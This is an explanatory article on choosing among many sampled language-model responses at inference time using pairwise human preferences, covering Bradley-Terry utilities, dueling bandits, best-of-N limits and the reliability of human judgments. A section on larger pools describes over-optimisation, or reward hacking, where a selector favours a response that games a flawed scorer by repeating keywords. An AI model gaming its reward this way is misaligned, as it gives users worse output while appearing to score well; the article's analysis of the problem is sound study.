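# Response optimisation at inference time: sampling many candidate responses and choosing among them with human feedback

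## Choosing one response from many by asking a person

Response optimisation at inference time is a way of getting a better answer from a language model without changing the model. A program collects many responses to one prompt, repeatedly shows a person two of them and records which one the person prefers, then returns the response that these choices favour most. Inference time is when a finished model is in use, as opposed to when its developers train it. Training adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. Here the weights stay the same, so the model is a *fixed model*, and the program only has to learn what the person likes.

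### Why one prompt gives many responses

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. The token is added to the text, and the process repeats with new scores based on the updated text until the response ends. A different pick near the start can lead to an entirely different response.

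A setting known as *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $\tau$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Raising the temperature makes sampled responses more varied because it brings the probabilities of different tokens closer together. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is about 7.4 times as likely as the other at temperature 0.5, 2.7 times at temperature 1, and 1.6 times at temperature 2. Some recent models do not allow this control. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores.

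The same prompt often gives different responses even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on one large open model and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because of the load on the server, which processes requests in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total, and occasionally the difference is enough to swap the two highest-scoring tokens. With software that kept the order constant, all 1,000 responses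 were identical. This accidental variation gives a person little to choose between, so a useful pool needs sampling at a temperature above zero.

### The loop

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, set out the interaction in its plainest form:

1. A person enters a prompt.
2. The fixed model generates a set of responses to it, the *response pool*.
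3. A program selects two responses from the pool and shows them to the person.
4. The person picks one. The program stores the pair with a 1 if the first response won and a 0 if the second did.
5. The program updates its estimate of what the person likes. It then goes back to step 3, unless a stopping rule tells it that it knows enough.
6. The program outputs one response from the pool.

One pass through steps 3 and 4 is a *comparison*. Pădurean and colleagues measure the final response against a baseline, which is the same model's response at temperature 0 before anyone has answered a question. The *win rate* is how often the person would prefer the final response to the baseline.

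Steps 3 and 5 are the difficult ones. Pădurean and colleagues generated 20 responses for most of their text prompts, including "What should I cook for dinner tonight?" Twenty responses form 190 pairs, and 100 responses form 4,950. Nobody will compare 190 pairs to choose one response, so the program has to pick a few informative pairs and draw conclusions about responses the person has never compared.

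### Utility and the Bradley-Terry model

To infer from a person's choices how much they like each response, the methods assume that each response has a *utility* for that person, an unobserved number that is higher the more they value the response. Asking people for this number directly works badly. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* that people are more willing to answer, and more reliable, when they only have to say which of two responses they prefer.

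Suppose the pool holds four dinner suggestions, with these utilities for one particular person:

| Response | Utility | Chance that the person prefers A to it |
|---|---|---|
| A: a quick, hot curry | 2.0 | – |
| B: a hot stew that takes an hour | 1.5 | 62% |
| C: a mild pasta bake that takes an hour | 0.5 | 82% |
| D: a mild roast that takes all afternoon | 0 | 88% |

The percentages come from the *Bradley-Terry model*, the standard assumption about how utilities turn into choices. If $u(x)$ is the utility of response $x$, the chance that the person prefers $x$ to $y$ is

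$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

A's utility is 0.5 higher than B's, so A beats B with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 0.62. A's utility is 2.0 higher than D's, so A beats D with probability 0.88. Two responses of equal utility each win half the time. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to all four utilities would change nothing, and setting D's utility to zero is a convention. Equal differences give equal odds, so C beats D 62% of the time, the same as A against B.

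The model allows for inconsistent choices. This person likes the curry best but will still pick the stew over it 38% of the time, perhaps from reading in a hurry. A single comparison between close responses is therefore weak evidence, and a program that treated each choice as final would often discard the best response.

### Embeddings and scoring models

To learn about pairs that it never shows, the program represents each response by an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists. A small *scoring model* then predicts the utility of a response from its embedding. The program fits this model to the recorded choices by looking for the settings under which the Bradley-Terry formula makes those choices most probable.

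Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, one for quickness and one for heat. The curry is (1, 1), the stew (0.5, 1), the pasta bake (0.5, 0) and the roast (0, 0). A scoring model that gives both numbers a weight of 1 and adds them up reproduces the four utilities exactly, but the program starts without knowing those weights. When the person picks the pasta bake over the roast, the program raises its weight on quickness, because the two dishes differ only in quickness, by 0.5. The curry and the stew differ in the same way, so the prediction that the curry beats the stew goes up by the same amount, although the person has compared neither.

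Every method of this kind depends on that transfer, which is only as good as the embedding. If the person cannot stand coconut and the curry is full of it, neither number reflects this, and the program will draw a confident conclusion from irrelevant evidence. Real embeddings are longer, and their entries have no readable labels. Pădurean and colleagues represent most of their texts with 64 numbers and use a weighted sum like the one above, while Lin and colleagues train a small neural network, which can also capture preferences that a weighted sum cannot.

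### From search engines to language models

The problem of choosing which pair to show next is older than language models. In a *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, a chooser repeatedly picks among options of unknown value and has to balance trying uncertain options to learn about them against using the one that looks best so far. In the ordinary version, each choice returns a number, like a payout. In a *dueling bandit* problem, the chooser picks two options and observes only which of them won.

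Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, named the dueling bandits problem in work on web search. A search company wants to know which of two ranking formulas serves its users better. Raw clicks are misleading because people tend to click results near the top. So the engine merges the two rankings into one list, and the user's clicks indicate which ranking they prefer, without the user noticing the comparison. Yue and Joachims also assumed that each option has a hidden utility, and that the difference between two utilities determines the probability of choosing one option over the other. The logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model is a common case of this link. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, studied the version with a finite list of options, such as a pool of responses. They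 suggested applying it to the taste of food, which has no natural scale for scores, though people can easily say "A tastes better than B".

Two groups applied the idea to language model responses in 2024. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, sampled 100 responses to each prompt and compared several rules for selecting the two to show. A few months later, Lin and colleagues, who mainly studied prompts, tested their own selection rule in the same setting. Both groups' response experiments used a *simulated user* instead of people. A model already trained on human preferences scored the responses, and the program drew each choice at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. These experiments can show whether one selection rule needs fewer comparisons than another if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but not whether people actually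 choose that way.

### Two goals

A search engine learns while it serves. Every poor ranking that it tries out is a poor ranking for somebody with a real question, and dueling bandit research therefore measures *regret*, the utility lost by showing options worse than the best one available. Verma, Dai and colleagues, in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, write it for $T$ rounds as

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(u(x^\star) - \frac{u(x_{t,1}) + u(x_{t,2})}{2}\right)$$

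where $x^\star$ is the best option and $x_{t,1}$ and $x_{t,2}$ are the two shown in round $t$. In the dinner example, showing the curry with the stew costs 0.25. Showing the pasta bake with the roast costs 1.75. Showing the curry next to itself costs nothing and teaches nothing, which is how a low-regret program ends up behaving once it is sure. Yue, Broder and colleagues also define a weaker form that counts only the better option of each pair. On that count the curry shown with the roast is free, which makes sense if the user can simply take the better of the two.

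The goal of *best-arm identification* is instead to find the best option (the best "arm", a term from the slot machines) with as few observations as possible, regardless of which options are shown along the way. The two goals can rank the same questions differently. With the two-number embedding, comparing curry with stew gives the scoring model the same information about quickness as comparing pasta bake with roast. The second comparison adds seven times as much regret, but identification ranks the two equally because each uses one question.

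Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the test subjects are patients, so every wrong treatment matters. A cosmetics firm testing several formulas for a cream cares only about the one it will sell. A person who wants one good dinner suggestion is like the cosmetics firm. They spend a little time reading the rejected suggestions but don't have to eat those meals, so best-arm identification suits this case. Low regret is a better goal when people must use whatever the program shows them, as with a search engine.

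It would be convenient if an algorithm for one goal also served the other, and in the long run it does not. Bubeck and colleagues measure the quality of the final recommendation by its *simple regret*, the gap between the best option and the one recommended: 0.5 if the program settles on the stew, 2.0 if it settles on the roast. They prove that if a method guarantees total regret along the way of order $\varepsilon(n)$ after $n$ rounds, then for some ordering of the options its expected simple regret is at least

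$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\varepsilon(n)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up and $D$ is a constant. The best regret methods achieve $\varepsilon(n) = \ln n$, and the bound then shrinks only like a power of $n$. Trying all options equally often makes simple regret fall exponentially fast. The reason is that a low-regret method soon stops trying the options that look inferior, and so it gathers evidence about them very slowly. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) supplies an extreme case: a learner that may choose its own prompts can keep regret low by returning again and again to one prompt for which it knows a good response, and learn nothing about the others.

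The theorem applies to ordinary bandits with numerical payoffs over many rounds. For small or moderate numbers of rounds, Bubeck and colleagues found that methods built for low regret can give the better final recommendation. Someone choosing a dinner will answer perhaps ten questions, which is few enough for this to happen. The theorem therefore shows that the final response is what to measure, but not which algorithm to use, and borrowing a selection rule from the regret literature is not in itself a mistake.

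Insisting on the single best response can also waste questions. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) measures how hard it is to identify the best option in an ordinary bandit by summing $1/\Delta_i^2$ over the inferior options, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the best. For gaps of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0 the sum is 4 + 0.44 + 0.25, so the stew, with its gap of 0.5, accounts for 85% of the difficulty. Most of the effort would go into separating two dinners that the person likes almost equally. Pădurean and colleagues avoid this by letting the program stop once it is confident that its choice is within a set margin of the best, so a margin of 0.5 would allow it to choose the stew.

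### Three related methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on preferences, also starts from comparisons. Developers collect tens of thousands of them from many people and use them to change the model's weights, which affects everyone who later uses the model. Choosing from a pool of responses doesn't change the weights and needs feedback only from the current user.

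Prompt optimisation searches over prompts instead of responses. In the version that Lin and colleagues study, the person still compares two responses, but each comes from a different wording of the request, and the result is a reusable prompt. They suggest choosing among responses when the prompt cannot be changed, for instance when a company wants to improve its model's answer to a customer's prompt.

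*Best-of-N* samples N responses, as the loop above does, and returns the one that a *reward model* ranks first. A reward model is a scoring model trained beforehand on many people's preferences, so no person takes part when the response is chosen. That makes best-of-N quick and effortless for the user. But if most people in the reward model's training data prefer a slow roast, best-of-N will also pick the roast for the person in the example, who prefers the curry 88% of the time.

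## What a larger pool of responses can and cannot offer

Selection can return only what the model has produced. If no response in the pool suggests a quick, hot curry, the person in the dinner example will end up with something they like less, however many questions they answer. Sampling more responses makes the pool more likely to contain a good one, but it also creates more opportunities for a bad response to get a high score by mistake.

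### How many samples it takes to include a good response

Suppose that a fraction $g$ of the responses a model would write to a prompt are good. One sample misses with probability $1-g$, so $N$ independent samples all miss with probability $(1-g)^N$, which is at most $e^{-gN}$. To keep the chance of a miss below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to take

$$N \ge \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

samples. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, build their theory of selection on this condition.

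For a 99% chance of including a good response, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 4.6. If one response in ten is good, 47 samples are enough; if one in a hundred is good, it takes 461. Raising the chance from 99% to 99.9% takes only 50% more samples. The pools of 20 that Pădurean and colleagues used for most of their text prompts would include a good response 88% of the time if one response in ten is good, and 18% of the time if one in a hundred is.

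People differ in which responses they consider good, so $g$ varies from person to person. A small pool can be enough for someone with common tastes, but someone with unusual tastes may need hundreds of responses to the same prompt. If the model never writes anything a person would like, $g$ is zero and a larger pool does not help.

### Making the responses differ

A larger pool adds little choice when its responses are similar. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, selected from up to 64 responses per prompt. They found that the gains levelled off early for headlines, paper titles and tweets, because such short responses differ little from one another, but continued for longer texts.

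Near-duplicates also waste comparisons. If a pool of 20 consists of five versions each of four dishes, 40 of its 190 pairs compare two versions of the same dish. The person's choice in such a pair is nearly random, and because the two embeddings are almost the same, it gives the scoring model almost no information about other responses. A program can drop any response whose embedding is very close to another's. But if the embeddings don't capture whether a recipe contains coconut, the program may drop the only curry without it.

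The simplest way to get more variety is to raise the temperature. This requires no knowledge of the person, but it makes the choice of every token more random, including tokens with only one right answer. If the right token has a probability of 99% at temperature 1 and a single wrong token has the other 1%, the right token's probability falls to 91% at temperature 2. A recipe with 20 such tokens would have no errors in them 82% of the time at temperature 1 and 15% of the time at temperature 2.

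A program can instead vary the prompt, adding "something quick" to one copy and "something spicy" to another. Suppose a person would like 1% of the responses to the plain prompt but 10% of the responses to the spicy version. A hundred samples from the plain prompt would include at least one they like 63% of the time. Twenty samples from each of five versions would do so 88% of the time, even if the other four versions contributed nothing. But somebody has to guess the right versions, and if none of the five suits the person, the varied pool may be worse than the plain one.

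A third option is for the program to add a persona to the prompt. A persona is a description of an imagined person, such as "a student with ten minutes to cook and a love of chillies". It changes several features at once, in combinations that real people might want, which is useful when nobody knows which features matter. But it makes the user's choices harder to interpret. If the user picks the student's curry over a retired cook's roast, the reason could be speed or spiciness. Prompts that vary one feature at a time would separate the two. The program can, however, keep a catalogue of personas and reuse what it learns about which ones suit a user.

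For a dinner question, combining a moderate temperature with a few varied prompts seems sensible, along with some samples from the original prompt in case the variations produce unsuitable answers.

### Diminishing returns

Once the pool contains a good response, further samples help only by adding a better one, which happens less and less often. The values in the table hold if utilities follow a normal distribution and the selector always finds the best response.

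| Responses in the pool | Expected utility of the best, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that the best has a higher utility than one new response | Upper bound on the divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 91% | 1.40 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 98% | 2.93 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 99.9% | 5.91 |

The first ten responses raise the expected best score by 1.5 standard deviations, and the next 990 add only 1.7. For large pools, the expected best score grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of responses.

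The third column is $N/(N+1)$, the probability that the best of $N$ responses beats one new response. Each of the $N+1$ responses is equally likely to be the best, so the new one is best with probability $1/(N+1)$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this win rate is an upper limit for best-of-N. The limit is nearly exact unless the model produces some response often enough to cause ties.

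These percentages would hold only if people always preferred the response with higher utility, but people are less consistent. If one standard deviation of utility equals one unit in the Bradley-Terry model, a person would prefer a response with the expected highest utility among 10 to an average response 82% of the time. This rises to 92% for 100 responses and 96% for 1,000, so the last tenfold increase in generated text adds four percentage points.

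### How far selection moves from the model

The last column of the table concerns the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much selection changes the distribution of responses. For each response, take the probability that best-of-N returns it, divide by the probability that the model writes it in a single try, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of this number over the responses that best-of-N returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing, and for best-of-N it satisfies

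$$\mathrm{KL} \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The $\ln N$ term arises because best-of-N can return only a response it has sampled, and $N$ tries make any particular response at most $N$ times as likely as one try. A response that outranks a fraction $u$ of the model's output becomes $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely, which is less than $N$ for responses below the very top. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives the rest of the formula.

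Researchers had often treated the formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model can write just two responses, each half the time, best-of-N with a large pool nearly always returns the better one, which nearly doubles that response's probability. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 3.62 for 100 samples and keeps growing as the pool does.

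In practice, the bound means the returned text is still something the model might plausibly have written. A response the model writes once in a million tries will be selected from a pool of 100 at most once in 10,000 tries. Selection therefore largely preserves the model's fluency, knowledge and blind spots.

Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the gain in average reward can grow only as the square root of the divergence, provided that very high rewards are about as rare as in a normal distribution. With normally distributed utilities, the limit for 100 responses is $\sqrt{2 \times 3.62}$, or 2.7 standard deviations. A perfect selector achieves 2.5, so there is little room for improvement without a different model or prompt.

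### Why a larger pool can give a worse response

Real selectors rank responses by imperfect scores. The top-scoring response is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high, because overestimated responses are more likely to come first. If utilities and errors are normally distributed with the same spread, half of the winner's scoring lead over the average response is error. With 10 responses, the winner's score is on average 1.1 standard deviations too high, and its real utility is 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 responses, both figures rise to 1.8, so a larger pool still improves the winner's real utility on average in this case.

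A larger pool can give a worse result when large scoring errors are more common than exceptional responses. Suppose that one response in 1,000 repeats "quick" and "spicy" in every line. The selector always gives such a response the highest score, although its utility is 3 standard deviations below the mean, but ranks all other responses perfectly. The chance that a pool contains such a response is about 1% with 10 responses, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The expected utility of the winner rises from 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with 10 responses to a peak of about 2.0 between 50 and 100. With 1,000, it falls to −0.7, which is worse than picking one response at random. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*.

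Using a real reward model to choose from a large pool can give worse results than taking a single response. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had the small language model Phi-3-Mini answer school mathematics problems and used four reward models to choose among 8,192 responses to each problem. Accuracy was 5.6% below that of a single response with the smallest reward model and 13.1% above it with the largest.

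Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, compared selection methods on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions, with 1,024 samples per question. Best-of-N with a general-purpose reward model averaged 53.5%, below the 62.3% for majority voting, which returns the most common answer and uses no reward model. On school mathematics, with a reward model trained for the task, best-of-N improved up to a larger number of samples before its error rate began to rise.

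A program can check the answers in all these tests, but it can't check a preference for curry. A scoring model fitted to ten of one person's choices will probably make larger errors than a reward model trained on many thousands. But the person can correct the scoring model, which best-of-N with a fixed reward model doesn't allow. If the program shows the person its top-ranked response before returning it, they will probably reject a recipe that says "spicy" in every line, and the program can then refit the scoring model.

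### When best-of-N is the right rule

Huang and colleagues analyse the trade-off mathematically. Let $s$ be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the model's own responses. Let $C$ measure how much more often an ideal selector would return its responses than the model writes them. If the ideal selector picks evenly among a good fraction $g$, then $C = 1/g$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

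$$\frac{C}{N} + s\sqrt{N}$$

As the pool grows, the first term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain the response an ideal selector would return, while the second term grows because the winner more often comes from the rare responses on which the reward model is least reliable. The best pool size is on the order of $(C/s)^{2/3}$, but nobody knows $C$ or $s$ for a particular prompt.

Even at the best pool size, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to $s^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to $s$. A reward model with a tenth of the error would cut the first shortfall by a factor of 4.6 and the second by a factor of 10. Huang and colleagues achieve the better rate with *InferenceTimePessimism*. The algorithm computes a cut-off score for the pool, discards responses that score below it and picks randomly among the rest, with probability proportional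 to how far each score exceeds the cut-off. A separate setting controls how strongly it favours high scores, so a larger pool doesn't push it further towards extreme responses.

In the mathematics test with the smallest reward model, this turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the largest reward model, plain best-of-N was slightly ahead, 13.1% to 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because answers in these tests are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in such cases.

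Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by using different measures. They judge a reward model by how often it puts two typical responses in the wrong order, and a selection method by its win rate instead of its average reward. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. However, a win rate counts a terrible response as just one loss, no matter how bad it is. That is reasonable when a bad response would only disappoint the user, but less so when it could cause serious harm.

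Over-optimisation still occurs on their measures when $N$ is too large. Their remedy is to pick at random from the top $1/M$ of the pool, with $M$ fixed in advance. With $M = 20$, the program picks from the top 5 of 100 responses or the top 50 of 1,000. In the repetitive recipe example, a pool of 1,000 contains one such response on average, and the program returns it about 2% of the time instead of 63%. The expected utility is about 2.0 standard deviations, the same as the peak for best-of-N, and stays there as the pool grows.

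Other remedies also adjust how far to trust high scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies a "soft" best-of-N, which favours high scores without always taking the highest. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) shows that the right amount of caution depends on how common extreme rewards are, and adapts the selection rule accordingly. For a small pool and a rough scoring model, choosing at random among the top few responses is the easiest of these remedies to implement. If the program can still ask the person questions, showing them those few responses is better.

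### Scoring a large pool cheaply

Reward models are often language models themselves and have to read every response. In tests by Ma and colleagues on one graphics card, reward models with about 8 billion weights took an average of 2.38 seconds to score 64 responses. Their alternative, a factorised ranking model, reuses the long list of numbers that the language model already computes to represent the text when it writes a response. A small network with 2.8 million weights turns these numbers for the prompt, the user's history and the response into a score, which takes 0.098 milliseconds for 64 responses. The software used in the tests has to recompute the lists in a separate pass, which adds 0.13 seconds, but this is still about 18 times faster than the reward models. With the ranking model, most of the time is spent writing the responses.

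They tested selection on nine datasets of personalised text, including headlines, answers to questions and explanations of product recommendations. They measured the quality of a response by its word overlap with a reference text for the particular user. An "oracle" that picked the response closest to the reference kept improving as the pool grew to 64 responses. The best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of the oracle's gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. The small network beat all four on every dataset. A larger version with 30 million weights achieved between 45% and 94% of the gain of an 8-billion-weight reward model trained specifically for each dataset.

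Ma and colleagues conclude that the model already writes well-personalised responses and that the difficulty lies in selecting them. The first claim is weaker than it looks, because the oracle selects responses using the same measure that is then used to score them. A larger pool contains more responses that share words with the reference by chance. A second measure of word overlap ranked the same response best in only 12% to 37% of pools. The network's choices still scored higher than the reward models' choices on this second measure, so the network learned more than the quirks of the first. However, Ma and colleagues did not ask the users which responses they preferred.

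The network probably did not learn individual tastes either, since giving it another user's information barely changed the quality of its selections. Ma and colleagues explain that the prompt already contains the user's history, so the personalisation happens when the model writes the responses. A network like this could, with little compute, narrow a large pool to a few promising responses for a person to compare, but it would not replace the person's choices.

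### What can be learned from good and bad responses

The results on best-of-N take a reward model as given. Hanneke and colleagues study when a program can learn to select good responses without one. In their setting, every response is either good or bad. The program receives training prompts, each with $k$ sampled responses labelled good or bad. It then gets a new prompt with $k$ responses and must pick a good one. The rule that separates good from bad is unknown but belongs to a known class.

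Whether the program can succeed depends on the class's *alignment dimension*. Given a list of $d$ pairs of responses, each pair with its prompt, there are $2^d$ ways to label one response in each pair good and the other bad. If the class has a rule matching each of these labellings, then knowing the labels of some pairs doesn't help predict the others. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest such list. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a program can learn to select, with any desired reliability, if and only if this number is finite.

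For example, suppose a person accepts a response whenever a weighted sum of its 64 embedding numbers exceeds a threshold. The class of such rules has an alignment dimension of at most 64, so it is learnable. If instead the good responses could be any set, the dimension is infinite, and no amount of training data helps with new prompts.

Picking one good response can be much easier than judging every response. For example, a person might accept all dishes up to a certain level of heat, where that level varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. No program can learn in advance which dishes the person will accept for a new prompt, but the mildest dish in the pool is always acceptable if any dish is. Hanneke and colleagues use a similar example to show that first learning a rule for classifying responses as good or bad, then applying it to the pool, can fail even when a good response can be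 selected. They leave open whether learning a numerical score, as the methods in the dinner example do, would avoid the problem.

Their own method trains a comparator, a function that predicts which of two responses is the good one. For each training prompt, it draws one pair of responses and keeps the pair as training data if exactly one of them is good. For a new prompt, it runs a tournament in which the comparator judges every pair in the pool, and returns the response with the most wins.

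The tournament works even though the comparator chooses arbitrarily between two good or two bad responses. Suppose the pool has at least one good response and $B$ bad ones, and the comparator always picks a good response over a bad one. Each good response then wins at least $B$ comparisons. A bad response can beat only other bad ones, so it wins at most $B-1$, and the response with the most wins is always good.

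The proof shows that learning is possible, but it requires far more data than one user could provide. If one response in ten is good and the program may fail 1% of the time ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the proof uses pools of $k = 53$ responses. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its bound on the number of training prompts is $k^2/\varepsilon$ times the alignment dimension. For a dimension of 64, that is about 18 million prompts with 53 labels each. Hanneke and colleagues leave open how few prompts would suffice.

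Good-or-bad labels suit tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but they leave out much of what matters in choosing a dinner. If the curry and the stew are both good, they get the same label, although the person prefers the curry. The theory also assumes that labels are free of error, while this person picks the stew over the curry 38% of the time. Comparing two responses shows which one the person prefers, but not whether either is good. Hanneke and colleagues describe learning from such preferences, with numerical rewards, as a harder problem that remains open.

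## What a person's choice between two responses shows

A program that selects from a response pool asks people to compare two responses instead of scoring each one. The usual argument for this is that people find it easier to choose than to score, that their choices are more consistent than their scores, and that each choice reflects a single underlying utility, which lets the program rank responses the person has never compared. Studies with human judges support each premise to some extent, although most of the judges were experts or paid workers dealing with someone else's request. Even if all three premises are true, the response a person prefers may not be the better one.

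### Whether choosing is easier

Once people have read the material, they choose between two items faster than they grade one, but a comparison gives them more to read. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, timed reading and judging separately. In one task, crowd workers graded a web page as non-relevant, relevant or highly relevant to a search query. In another, they picked the more relevant of two pages. After reading, workers took an average of 1.8 seconds to choose and 2.6 seconds to grade. Including reading time, a comparison took 34 seconds and a grade took 24.

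Comparing has a clearer advantage over a detailed assessment. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge responses to 30 legal tasks. A language model had written the responses, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. For each task, a lawyer either compared three responses in pairs or scored each one against a checklist written by legal experts. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median scoring took 4.7 minutes. Comparisons also put the higher-quality response first more often, 66.9% of the time against 54.2% for scores. This is good evidence against long checklists, but lawyers might have been just as quick if they only had to give a mark out of ten.

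The number of pairs can cancel out any time saved by comparing items instead of scoring them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both score and compare Chinese paintings. Scoring 150 paintings took about 7 hours of expert time. Comparing them took 108 hours, because each group of 50 paintings gave 612 pairs, even with only half of the possible pairs used.

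### Whether choices are more consistent

The same experiment allows a direct comparison of consistency, because the experts, paintings and criteria were the same under both methods. Zhao and colleagues converted the scores into choices, so that a painting with a 4 beat a painting with a 3. All five experts in a group agreed on 28.7% of pairs when their choices were derived from scores, and on 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. One reason is that people use a scale differently. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of scores at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81%.

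Comparing responses avoids differences in how people use a rating scale, but this advantage mostly disappears when a program has only one user. That user's own ratings can still drift. Someone who gives the first decent recipe 9 out of 10 has little room to score a better one higher, but can always pick the better one in a comparison.

Comparisons can also be less reliable than ratings. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports an experiment in which people judged automatic summaries by either rating or ranking them. Ranking took less working time to give reliable results on coherence, but it was less reliable than rating on repetition. Most of the summaries had little repetition, and the judges found it hard to rank them because ranking forced them to find a difference. On a rating scale, they could give every summary full marks.

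### Three sources of disagreement

Two people who compare the same responses often choose differently. In the lawyers' experiment, each choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers generally saw different versions of the responses. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two experts agreed on an average of 71.4% of the pairs. The disagreement in both cases combines differences in taste, near ties, and people's inconsistency with themselves. Each cause has a different consequence for a program that serves one user.

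Such a program is supposed to find *differences between people*. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) includes a manual analysis of 200 comparisons on which people disagreed. Some prompts had more than one sensible reading, and each response answered a different one. In other cases people wanted different lengths or layouts, or disagreed about whether the model should have refused. A developer who trains one reward model for everybody has to average over these differences, whereas a program with one user can learn, for example, that this person likes short answers without headings.

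*Near-ties* cause much of the remaining disagreement but do little harm, because either response would serve about as well. In an experiment for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people judged 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. Among the five judges kept in the analysis, 63% of disagreements were between one judge who declared a tie and another who picked an answer. When two judges both picked an answer, they usually picked the same one.

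Adding a "no difference" button can reduce agreement between judges. In Hui and Berberich's study, crowd workers pressed one for 39% of pairs, and agreement was 0.50 without the button and 0.25 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People apparently differ in how small a difference they call a tie. Zhao and colleagues' experts declared ties in anywhere from none to 25.7% of their comparisons. This is less of a problem with a single user, because the program only has to learn one person's threshold, and a tie indicates that the two utilities are close.

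*One person's inconsistency* is the hardest of the three to deal with. The most relevant test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). People compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history, and only one response in each pair drew on notes about the person's life. Ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time.

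Suppose that someone picks a particular response with probability $p$ on each occasion, independently of the last. The chance that they make the same choice twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. If all the pairs were alike, then, each participant would have picked the response they generally favoured four times out of five. The person in the dinner example would repeat their choice between curry and stew 53% of the time and between curry and roast 79% of the time, so the amount of noise in that example is realistic. But 75 comparisons are few. Even if they were all independent, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

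Experts were more consistent over a shorter interval. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs in each expert's work, with at least ten other pairs in between, and the experts gave the same answer 78.3% to 93.3% of the time. The experts were trained, judged one stated criterion at a time, and may have remembered some of the pairs.

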